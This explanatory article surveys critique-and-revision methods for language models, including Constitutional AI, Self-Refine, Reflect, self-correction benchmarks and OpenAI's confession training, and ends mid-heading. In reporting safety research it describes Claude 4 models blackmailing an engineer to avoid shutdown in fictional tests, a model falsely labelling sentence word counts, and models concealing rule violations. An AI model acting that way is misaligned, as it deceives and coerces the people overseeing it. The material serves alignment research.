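# Critique and revision: language models rewriting their own answers against principles

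## How a model drafts, critiques and revises an answer

In critique and revision, a language model (the kind of AI system that underlies chatbots) writes an answer, criticizes it, and then rewrites it. The model often criticizes the answer by checking it against a written rule. Developers use the procedure to improve a single reply while a model is answering a user, and during training to produce rewritten replies for a model to learn from.

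*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains the steps with a prompt in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model's first answer, the draft, complies and recommends a nonexistent app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then add a pre-written request for the model to identify how its answer is harmful, unethical, toxic or illegal. The model responds with a critique, which says that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers then use a second pre-written request to have the model remove the harmful content, and the model writes a revision that advises strongly against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

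A language model continues the text it is given. When it writes the revision, that text includes its draft and its criticism of the draft, so it can use the criticism even though the model itself hasn't changed. Bai and colleagues then remove everything between the original prompt and the revision. The result has the same form as any other question and answer, so the model can criticize and revise it again.

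The researchers wrote 16 pairs of critique and revision requests, each stressing a somewhat different kind of harm, and drew one pair at random for every round. They call each pair a principle. More generally, a principle is a written instruction about what an answer should be like or should avoid, and a constitution is the whole set of principles. In 2022, the model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so the researchers had to add worked examples to the prompt. A model can also skip the critique and rewrite from the draft alone, which is called direct revision.

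### Improving an answer and improving a model

Revising an answer leaves the model itself unchanged, so it is as likely as before to write a bad draft when the next person asks about a neighbour's wifi. To make the improvement last, developers have to train the model on the revision.

The simplest way to change how a model answers is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. It adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that text like the examples becomes more likely. Another common method uses human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the preference model, which scores answers by predicting how people would judge them. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then makes the original model more likely to give high-scoring answers.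 Constitutional AI fine-tunes a model on revised answers, then applies reinforcement learning using AI judgements about harm instead of human ones.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, describes a coding agent that writes a fix for a software problem, runs the tests, reads the error messages, criticises its own work and tries again. This process affects only the fix it is working on. Developers later fine-tune the model on the successful and failed attempts, which affects every fix it writes from then on.

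### Where the feedback comes from

The coding agent also differs from the wifi example in that its test results come from outside the model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use the term intrinsic self-correction for revision in which the model relies only on its own abilities. External feedback is information from outside the model, such as a test result, a search result, a person's comment or another model's criticism. Telling a model that its answer is wrong is also external feedback, even without an explanation.

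A written principle does not determine whether self-correction is intrinsic. People wrote the principle used in the wifi critique, but it only set the standard. The model still had to work out for itself whether and where the draft fell short, so this was intrinsic self-correction.

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge when it writes the draft usually still lacks it when it writes the critique. External feedback can supply what is missing, though Tayal and colleagues point out that a model may read an accurate error message and still blame the wrong part of its program. On *RefineBench* (2025), a test set of 1,000 problems in 11 domains, most models gained little from five rounds of unaided revision, but most improved significantly when they received feedback. Without the checklist used for grading, they had trouble telling what needed work. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*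 (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer gains from unaided revision on some tasks, particularly those with answers that are easy to check.

### Self-Refine: the loop as an algorithm

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned the procedure into a general algorithm for use at answer time, with no training. One model does all the work under three different prompts: one for writing a draft, one for giving feedback and one for refining. Each prompt contains a few worked examples of its step. Call the model $\mathcal{M}$, the user's input $x$ and the three prompts $p_{\text{gen}}$, $p_{\text{fb}}$ and $p_{\text{refine}}$. The symbol $\|$ means that one piece of text follows another. The draft is

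$$y_0 = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x).$$

In round $t$, counting from zero, the model writes a critique of the current version:

$$fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t).$$

It then writes the next version:

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t).$$

In the last two formulas, the model critiques an answer using only the input and the current version, but revises it using all earlier versions and critiques. The longer history should help it avoid repeating mistakes.

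Between critique and revision, the algorithm checks a stopping rule, $\text{stop}(fb_t, t)$. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, four in the main experiments, or when the critique contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score. The current version then becomes the answer, though some tasks used a different rule. For acronyms, where one change might improve pronunciation but spoil spelling, the algorithm kept the version with the highest score from the model's own feedback. In one run, the scores were 11, 17, 12 and then 17 out of 25.

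Madaan and colleagues wanted critiques to be specific and actionable, so that each one points to particular words or lines and proposes a change. In one of their examples, a program adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop. The model criticizes the loop as slow, suggests the formula $n(n+1)/2$, and uses it in the revision.

They tested three OpenAI models, among the strongest at the time, on seven tasks. Each cell in the table below gives the score without the loop, then with it.

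| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Making code easier to read | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| School mathematics | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
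| Inventing acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20–30 given concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

Madaan and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 percentage points, but that average combines different measures. The mathematics row shows the share of problems solved. The conversation row shows how often a language model preferred each reply when comparing the two, so each pair of figures adds up to 100. GPT-4's gain of 49.2 points means that the judge picked the revised reply about three times as often as the original. Human judges, who could also call a tie, preferred GPT-4's revised reply in 54% of cases and the original in 16%.

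In mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points. The critiques explain why: in 94% of instances ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. A chain of reasoning can read smoothly and still contain one wrong operation, and a critique that misses the error gives the revision nothing to fix. Outside information helped somewhat. When the researchers let the model revise only those answers that were in fact wrong, GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1% to 68.9% and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.8%. (An appendix describes the ordinary mathematics loop as also using the correct answer to decide when to move on, so even the tiny gains in the table may not be purely intrinsic.)

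Critiques appear to improve an answer more than a second attempt alone. On code speed, ChatGPT scored 23.9 without revision, 24.8 when it revised without a critique, 26.0 with vague critiques and 27.5 with specific ones. The scores rise in the expected order, but the margins of error on the first and last are more than three points each. The difference was larger on sentiment reversal, where the score was 43.2 with specific critiques and 31.2 with vague ones, and the method failed completely without critiques.

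The researchers also examined 35 failures in code and mathematics. In 33%, the critique put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. In the remaining 6%, the critique was good but the model carried it out badly. These models mostly failed at the critique, but a smaller model, Vicuna-13B, also struggled with revision and often repeated its answer even when the researchers gave it correct feedback.

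Self-Refine's figures are now mainly of historical interest, and some of them depended on a weak initial prompt. When Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a clearer initial prompt for fitting many concepts into a sentence, it scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after.

### Reflect: revising against a supplied constitution

Self-Refine takes its standards from the examples in its prompts, so a new task needs new examples. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a loop in which the user supplies a constitution and changes nothing else. Like Self-Refine, the loop runs at answer time and needs no training.

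The model first writes a draft with the whole constitution in its prompt. It then scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If the lowest score is below a threshold, which Bell and colleagues set at 3, the model critiques the draft on the failing principles and then revises it, all in a single pass. Otherwise, the model returns the draft unchanged, which saves computation and avoids needless rewriting of good drafts. The critique has to come before the revision because a critique written afterwards could only justify changes the model had already made.

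One test conversation for Reflect concerns a parent who wants a child to do chores. The constitution includes a deliberately odd principle, to bring major events in US history into every answer. The model, Mistral 7B, scored its own draft 1 out of 5 on that principle. Its critique suggested the Great Depression as an example of families pulling together, and the revised advice on chore charts mentions it. The revision follows the constitution more closely, which is Reflect's aim, though the advice is not obviously better.

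The principles were odd because Bell and colleagues wanted ones that developers had not already trained the models to follow. They wrote two constitutions, of 12 and 10 principles, and tested each on 500 prompts with GPT-4.1-Mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Mistral 7B. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers on each principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. Violations fell in all six combinations of model and constitution. The largest drop was Claude's on the 12 principles, from 47.3% to 13.3%, and the smallest was Mistral's on the same set, from 4.0% to 2.9%. GPT-4.1-Mini's average score on that set rose only from 4.55 to 4.65 while its violations fell from 7.7% to 3.5%, so the loop was mostly correcting occasional bad failures.

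These comparisons are fairly strict in one respect, because the constitution had already informed the drafts. The judge is a weaker part of the comparisons. It agreed with human raters on what counts as a violation 89% of the time for one constitution and 81% for the other, about as often as the raters agreed with each other, but Bell and colleagues suspect that it favours answers that explicitly name each principle. Accuracy on school mathematics held steady, but on a general knowledge test it fell from 87.6% to 85.8%. The drafts already showed the full loss, so it was caused by the constitution rather than the revision.

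On the 12-principle constitution, Reflect used about five times as much text as a plain answer, and a version of Self-Refine that Bell and colleagues adapted to work from a constitution used 28 times as much. The adapted Self-Refine reduced violations to 1.4% and Reflect to 3.5%, a bigger difference than Bell and colleagues suggest when they call the two rates comparable. On an easier constitution of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, where fewer than 1% of the drafts' scores were violations, the adapted Self-Refine slightly raised the rate and Reflect slightly lowered it.

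Bell and colleagues adapted Self-Refine because, when they ran it unmodified, the model sometimes ignored the constitution and criticised answers by values it probably already had from training, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so its revisions followed the supplied principles less well. They do not report how often the model did this, but it is a difficulty for anyone who wants to steer a model with written principles, because a critique can be fluent and sensible and still apply the wrong standard. They rewrote the prompts and examples to make the critique follow the constitution.

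Prompting is one way around the problem. In November 2026, much the same group tried another in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained models to draft, critique and revise in one continuous response, under principles supplied only at answer time.

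## Training models on their own revised answers

The supervised stage of Constitutional AI applies the loop from the wifi example to a large set of prompts, then fine-tunes a model on the revised answers. Bai and colleagues began with a helpful-only model, which they had trained on human feedback to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. This model tends to comply with harmful requests, so many of its drafts need fixing.

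The helpful-only model drafted answers to 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful responses. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts while trying to provoke earlier models, and a language model generated the rest from examples. The helpful-only model then critiqued and revised each answer four times, each time under a principle drawn at random, which produced about 731,000 revisions.

One sample prompt is a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The draft answer recommends taking small items such as candy and batteries. The first critique is that this gives practical help with a crime, and the first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique describes that answer as perfect, and the second revision hardly changes it. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, presumably because the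 principle drawn for that round was about suitability for children. The fourth revision drops the mention of the law.

Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. This model had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant. (The paper's introduction mentions only the final revisions, but its methods section specifies every round.) From these examples, the model learns to give the revised kind of answer without first writing a draft or critique. To keep it useful, the researchers also trained it on two answers from the helpful-only model to each of 135,296 ordinary requests.

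In the later reinforcement-learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. These choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, are used to train the preference model that supplies the reward. This stage involved no further critique or revision, and it made the model considerably less harmful than training on the revisions alone had.

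### What the revisions changed

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with preference models trained on human judgements. Harmlessness scores rose with every round, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. Some of that fall is unavoidable, since advice against theft doesn't help someone who wants to steal. The later gains in harmlessness are less certain, because preference models become less reliable at high scores. The researchers read samples and found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and the later ones made small changes.

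Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues expected a wider range of principles to make the answers more varied and so help the reinforcement learning, but they did not measure this.

Crowdworkers then talked to the trained models and chose between pairs of answers. They judged the model trained on revisions less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm. They also found it less helpful than either. The other two models had been through reinforcement learning and this one had not, so the comparison can't show whether revisions or human labels make better training data. Bai and colleagues mainly wanted the supervised stage to give reinforcement learning a better starting point.

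### Whether the critiques were necessary

Bai and colleagues also tried having models revise their answers without a critique. For small models, revisions that followed a critique scored as more harmless. For large models, they scored as only very slightly more harmless. In samples from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. The principles may have contributed to some of the overstatement, because four of the 16 call for the strongest argument against the answer or for improving it.

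A revision can succeed after a bad critique because the revision request already names what to remove. If a capable model has just given advice on shoplifting and is then asked to remove anything illegal, it hardly needs a critique to find the problem. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Their own samples weaken that argument because they include inaccurate critiques, which don't reliably explain why the answer changed. They also compared only the scores of the revisions, and did not train separate models on revisions made with and without critiques to see which model was better.

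Later work with small models shows how faults in the revisions can pass into the trained model. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, training it on 10,000 revised conversations and then on 5,000 pairs of answers ranked by GPT-4o. The share of attacks that drew a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%, but a general helpfulness score also fell by 9.8%. The model began to repeat friendly sign-offs at the end of its answers, which Zhang traced to revisions full of repeated emojis. Zhang blames the model's small size but did not train a larger one for comparison. Filtering out the damaged revisions might have been enough to prevent the problem.

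Other small models failed earlier in the loop. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports that Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often missed the harm in their drafts, and that some critiques suggested improvements to a harmful answer. Llama-3.1 often noticed the harm but added warnings instead of removing the harmful content. Fine-tuning on revisions like these would teach a model to give harmful answers with warnings attached.

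### Claude's constitution as a source of training data

Anthropic has used forms of Constitutional AI on its Claude models since 2023. In January 2026, it replaced its constitution, a list of standalone principles, with a long document that explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways. Claude uses this document to produce training data for future models, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that fit it and rankings of possible answers.

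*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours judgement over strict rules, partly because training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics. A model that learned to do this even when it didn't help the person might also learn that protecting itself from blame matters more than meeting people's needs.

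They accept that clear rules make violations easier to spot. This matters for critique and revision because a critique that an answer helps a shoplifter is much easier to check than a critique that it shows poor judgement.

### Teaching Claude Why

In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses its constitution to correct this behavior. Tests of this kind give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three types of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

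They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions to think about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. The answers in the new transcripts explained why the assistant behaved well, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

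Training on near-copies of a test can fix the tested behaviour and leave the underlying problem alone, so the researchers also built a less similar dataset, called "difficult advice". Here the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only advises. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold and suggests ways to speed up the approvals instead. The pipeline has six steps:

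1. Claude's developers split the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. They generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes.
3. Claude drafts a prompt for each scenario.
4. Claude reviews the prompt and improves it, for example by making the user sound more like a real person.
5. Claude answers the prompt under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
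6. A new instance of Claude reviews the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

Training on this dataset reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. It took only 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 85 million for the near-copies of the test. The researchers then removed steps to see which ones mattered. The rate was 2% without step 4, a difference within the margin of error, and 19% without step 6.

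Training on the dataset without the final rewrite barely improved on Claude Sonnet 4's starting figure of 22%. Claude had been instructed to follow the constitution when it wrote those answers, so the instruction helped far less than revising the answers afterwards. It isn't clear why, since instructions alone had worked well on the near-copies of the test.

The effect is large, but the evidence comes from one company and covers three types of scenario. The full dataset produced the best overall result on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour, but Kutasov and colleagues report the effect of removing steps only for the three scenarios. They also removed the review and the rewrite together and did not test a rewrite without a review. Bai and colleagues' results with large models give some reason to suspect that the rewrite accounted for most of the effect.

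Anthropic also trains models on documents, such as blog posts and stories, that discuss the constitution or portray AI systems that follow it. The critique is more explicit for these documents. A new instance of Claude lists the problems with each one and then writes a better version, or copies the document if it is already good. Training on a large collection of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though Kutasov and colleagues do not report how much the rewriting contributed.

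Stronger models may not need a separate rewrite. Kutasov and colleagues think newer models could combine steps 5 and 6. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) used a similar pipeline without the final rewrite. Claude Opus 5 improved each prompt, answered it again with the relevant part of the constitution in view, and scored the results so that weak examples could be filtered out. The researchers then trained small add-ons to open models on the data. In Qwen3.5-4B, the add-ons almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in simulated workplace tests. Lowet and Kurzeja did not try the same data with a rewrite, so their result shows only that training can work without one. The study is also not fully independent of Anthropic, since Lowet was in the company's fellowship programme.

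### Reflect-Reasoning: training the process itself

The methods described so far train a model on finished answers and discard the critiques. If developers change the constitution, they may have to generate new training data and retrain the model. Reflect-Reasoning avoids this by training the model to critique and revise its answers. Bell and colleagues tried it on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

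In the first phase, the model learns the format. It writes a draft, given 8 to 15 principles from a pool of 125. A larger model, GPT-4.1, then either keeps the draft or writes a critique and a revision. Bell and colleagues dropped some of the examples with unchanged drafts, so that two thirds of the remaining examples contained a revision. They then fine-tuned the smaller model on the full sequence, from draft to final answer.

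The second phase uses reinforcement learning to improve the quality of the reasoning. The model writes four complete responses to each prompt. With the default settings, the reward for each response is

$$R = 0.2\,(r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{draft}} + r_{\text{revision}} + r_{\text{both}} + r_{\text{rank}}) + 0.1\,r_{\text{length}}.$$

- $r_{\text{format}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and rewards the correct structure.
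- $r_{\text{draft}}$ is 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether an AI judge thinks the draft beats, ties with or loses to an answer from the original model.
- $r_{\text{revision}}$ is 1 if the judge prefers the revision to the draft, 0 for a tie or no revision, and −0.3 if the judge prefers the draft.
- $r_{\text{both}}$ is 2 if the draft and the revision both win their comparisons, and otherwise 0.
- $r_{\text{rank}}$ runs from 1 for the best final answer of the four to −1 for the worst.
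- $r_{\text{length}}$ is 0 up to 512 tokens and then falls gradually to −1.

The draft term stops a model from earning easy rewards by writing bad drafts and fixing them. The revision term, however, strongly favours revising. Ignoring ties, revising increases the expected reward from that term if the revision wins more than about 23% of the time. In tests, which mostly used difficult prompts, the trained models revised over 90% of their drafts. Qwen-3.8-27B revised all of them, compared with 21% when it was prompted but not trained.

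Bell and colleagues tested the models on 16 principles they had held back from training, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Reflect-Reasoning had win rates of 82.5% to 94.7%, counting ties as half a win, against the original models with the same principles in a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation). Its win rates were 66.8% to 86.9% against prompted critique and revision, an adapted version of Reflect. The table shows how much of that second advantage remained when both methods chose to revise.

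| Model | Win rate over prompted critique and revision | When both methods revised |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8% | 55.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5% | 58.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 82.2% | 64.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9% | 82.9% |

Training seems to have produced better revisions for Mistral and Tulu. For the two Olmo models, much of the advantage came from revising more often, and the remaining margin could be chance. The trained models' final answers were also about twice as long on average, though most win rates changed little when the comparison was limited to answers of similar length.

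Reflect-Reasoning also did better than prompted critique and revision on medical and financial principles, with win rates of 57.2% to 86.3%. It did much worse on legal principles, where Qwen's win rate on a set of 12 was 12.0%. Bell and colleagues left the legal results out of their main findings because they doubted the judge's reliability there.

Bell and colleagues hired 162 people to check the AI judge's decisions. On the held-back principles, the judge agreed with the human majority in 96.6% of comparisons with a system prompt, but in only 60.7% of comparisons with prompted critique and revision. In the comparisons with critique and revision, Reflect-Reasoning won 69.9% of individual human judgements, but 83.7% of the AI judge's decisions on the same answers. People therefore preferred the trained model, but probably by less than the main results suggest.

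Training also relies on an AI judge, but the judge doesn't have to be stronger than the model being trained. When the original Tulu model was the judge in the second phase, the trained version had a win rate of 79.7% over prompted critique and revision, up from 64.4% after the first phase alone.

BBQ, a test of social bias with known answers, revealed a problem that these comparisons had missed. In some of its questions, the text makes clear which person is the right answer. Under principles against stereotyping, the original model got 48.8% of these right and the Reflect-Reasoning model got 5.4%, because it tended to answer "unknown". Under principles in favor of choosing people by stereotype, accuracy also fell, from 89.4% to 10.8%. With no principles, it fell only from 86.9% to 80.0%, so the trained model seems to default to "unknown" when given principles, almost regardless of their content.

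## Whether models can find and report their own faults

Critique and revision relies on a model noticing faults that it failed to avoid when writing its draft. This is plausible because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve but only a minute or two to check. On the other hand, a model that understood a flaw might have avoided it in the draft.

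Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested both arguments at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the summary gives the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the setting is a video game, and the revision changes the answer to a kingdom in Minecraft.

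The researchers fine-tuned each model on human examples of six tasks at once:

- answering the question;
- judging whether an answer contains a flaw;
- writing a critique of an answer;
- judging whether a critique is valid and helpful;
- revising an answer in response to a critique;
- direct revision, from the answer alone.

Without this joint training, a critic might find flaws simply because it had more knowledge than the writer. Here one model wrote both the answer and the critique, so any knowledge it used in the critique should also have been available when it wrote the answer.

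### Critiques as help for people

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the best model. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws.

That figure could be misleading if people accepted whatever the model suggested. To check, the researchers had writers plant a hard-to-spot flaw in their summaries and record it. People given critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone. The writers judged 71% of the flaws listed with help to be valid, and 73% of those listed without it. Most of the extra flaws therefore seem to be as valid as the others, though the largest increase was in minor ones.

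The model's critiques also helped people find flaws in its own summaries. People working alone found something wrong with 54% of the summaries, and people who saw the critiques found something wrong with 78%. More capable models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. So a model can describe flaws that it did not avoid, but not reliably. Human critiques were considerably more helpful, and in this experiment the model had several attempts and a person to discard the bad ones.

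### Critiques as help for the model

Critique and revision usually has no person to discard bad critiques. Saunders and colleagues tested this case by having models revise their own summaries, with and without a critique. Each model then compared the original with the revision and kept the one it judged less likely to contain a flaw.

Revision improved the larger models' summaries but had little or no effect on those of smaller models. When the researchers removed the option of keeping the original, the smaller models did very badly at revising from critiques.

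Even large models did no better with a single critique than with direct revision. They did better than direct revision when they wrote several critiques and used the one they rated most helpful. But writing several direct revisions and picking the best was also competitive, and may have worked better. Some of the benefit credited to critiques may therefore come from having several attempts to choose from. The results are noisy, but they fit those of Constitutional AI, where critiques were often inaccurate and made little difference to large models' revisions.

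### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A model may recognize a bad answer without being able to say why it is bad. Saunders and colleagues looked for this by comparing how well models generate answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and critique them. They measured all three abilities on one scale, the quality of the answers each produces.

- For generating, the model writes one answer.
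- For discriminating, the model writes two answers and keeps the one it judges less likely to contain a flaw.
- For critiquing, the model writes two answers and critiques them. A person checks the critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid criticism wins.

Suppose 50% of answers are good with generating alone, 60% with discriminating and 55% with critiquing. Critiques help, but the model's judgement alone helps more. The 5-point gap between discriminating and critiquing suggests that the judgement draws on something the critiques leave out.

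Saunders and colleagues found that a model can rate a summary as poor and still fail to write down the reason. This gap between rating and explaining stayed about the same size as models became more capable. It is a problem for anyone who reads critiques to learn what is wrong with an answer.

The missing information may not be a specific flaw, though. A model might mark an answer down because it recognises the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be weak. The gap also depends on the task. It appeared in a logic puzzle about choosing true and false values, but models did better at critiquing than at discriminating on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. The method gives critiques some advantage, since a model can guess at a flaw and rely on the checker to reject wrong guesses.

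### The same error under another name

Whether a model states a flaw may also depend on whose mistake it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error in two positions. When the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and adds that the answer is 3, the model replies that this is wrong. If the error is instead placed at the start of the model's own reply, the model ends the reply without correcting it.

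A model that corrects the user's error evidently has the knowledge to correct its own. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

Here $P$ is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is $1 - 0.2/0.8$, or 75%. A model that recovers from 20% in both positions has a blind spot of zero, so a low figure does not mean that a model is good at correcting errors. (Tsui also sets the blind spot to zero if a model never recovers from the user's errors.)

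The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to make many of these corrections. But every reply in the test contained an error, so the result does not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

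Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so models rarely see a mistake followed by a correction. In five common instruction datasets, the typical example contained no words like "Wait" or "Hmm", which often introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

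To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets, and the model's blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, but the improvement carried over to mathematical tests. This suggests the model learned to correct itself, not just more mathematics. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models when the same error appeared as the user's and as the model's own. Shifting this activity towards the pattern for a user's error made the models correct more of their own errors, with no change to the text. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it probably works in some other way.

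### Natural errors are harder to catch

These results come mainly from errors that researchers put into a model's reply. The model would not have made many of these errors itself, so it is not surprising that it can recognise them elsewhere. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as the user's errors, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. A better prompt might help models catch some of the others, but around nine in ten natural errors remained after the change that had worked so well on planted ones. The objection that a model would have avoided any flaw it understood is therefore much stronger for natural errors than it would seem from the 64.5% figure.

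Self-Correction Bench also differs from critique and revision in that nobody asks the model to check its reply. By contrast, in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and told the model to name and correct any wrong result. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory.

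The table shows how often models explicitly rejected the claim in six of the 12 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Request to check only | Claim repeated by user | Claim repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 16.7% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0.0% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0% | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
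| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 76.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

At least one outside label produced a statistically significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the best label in each of those 10 added 23 to 93 percentage points. Repetition alone does not explain this, because repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points. Setting the claim apart with plain brackets or a neutral tag helped somewhat, with Qwen2.5-72B rejecting 33% to 40% of the claims. When the researchers instead gave Qwen a general warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it rejected only 3.3%.

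The labels made little difference to the final answers. Models often recalculated the right result without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong, so the labels mostly changed what the models reported. Someone who reads only the critique might therefore conclude that a flawed draft was sound.

Each combination had only 30 tasks. Chen and colleagues chose tasks where the model had failed to correct the error unprompted, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. They also knew which claim to repeat because they had planted it, whereas a developer would first have to find the error.

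Agents that use outside software show a similar pattern. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, planted tool-use errors in 968 conversations and tested 12 models. The models did much worse at finding and repairing errors attributed to themselves than at criticising other conversations.

Developers can respond by giving the draft to a separate model or a new instance of the same one, as Anthropic does when it has a new instance of Claude rewrite training answers. Tsui suggests that passing answers between models this way could partly overcome the blind spot. Based on the results on natural errors, the gain would probably be modest if both copies share the same misunderstanding.

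### Confessions: a separate reward for honesty

A model may also recognise a fault but have an incentive to hide it. If training rewards answers that look good to a judge, admitting to a shortcut could reduce the model's reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive.

After answering, the model receives a new instruction to write a confession, a separate report on the answer. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so a model can earn one reward for an answer that cheats and another for admitting it.

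In one example, a user asks for a chef's letter in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model has trouble counting words exactly, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number is right. In its confession, it reports that it failed to meet the word counts.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Since that figure includes cases where the model behaved well, the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed about one violation in five.

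### Why confessing might be easier than lying

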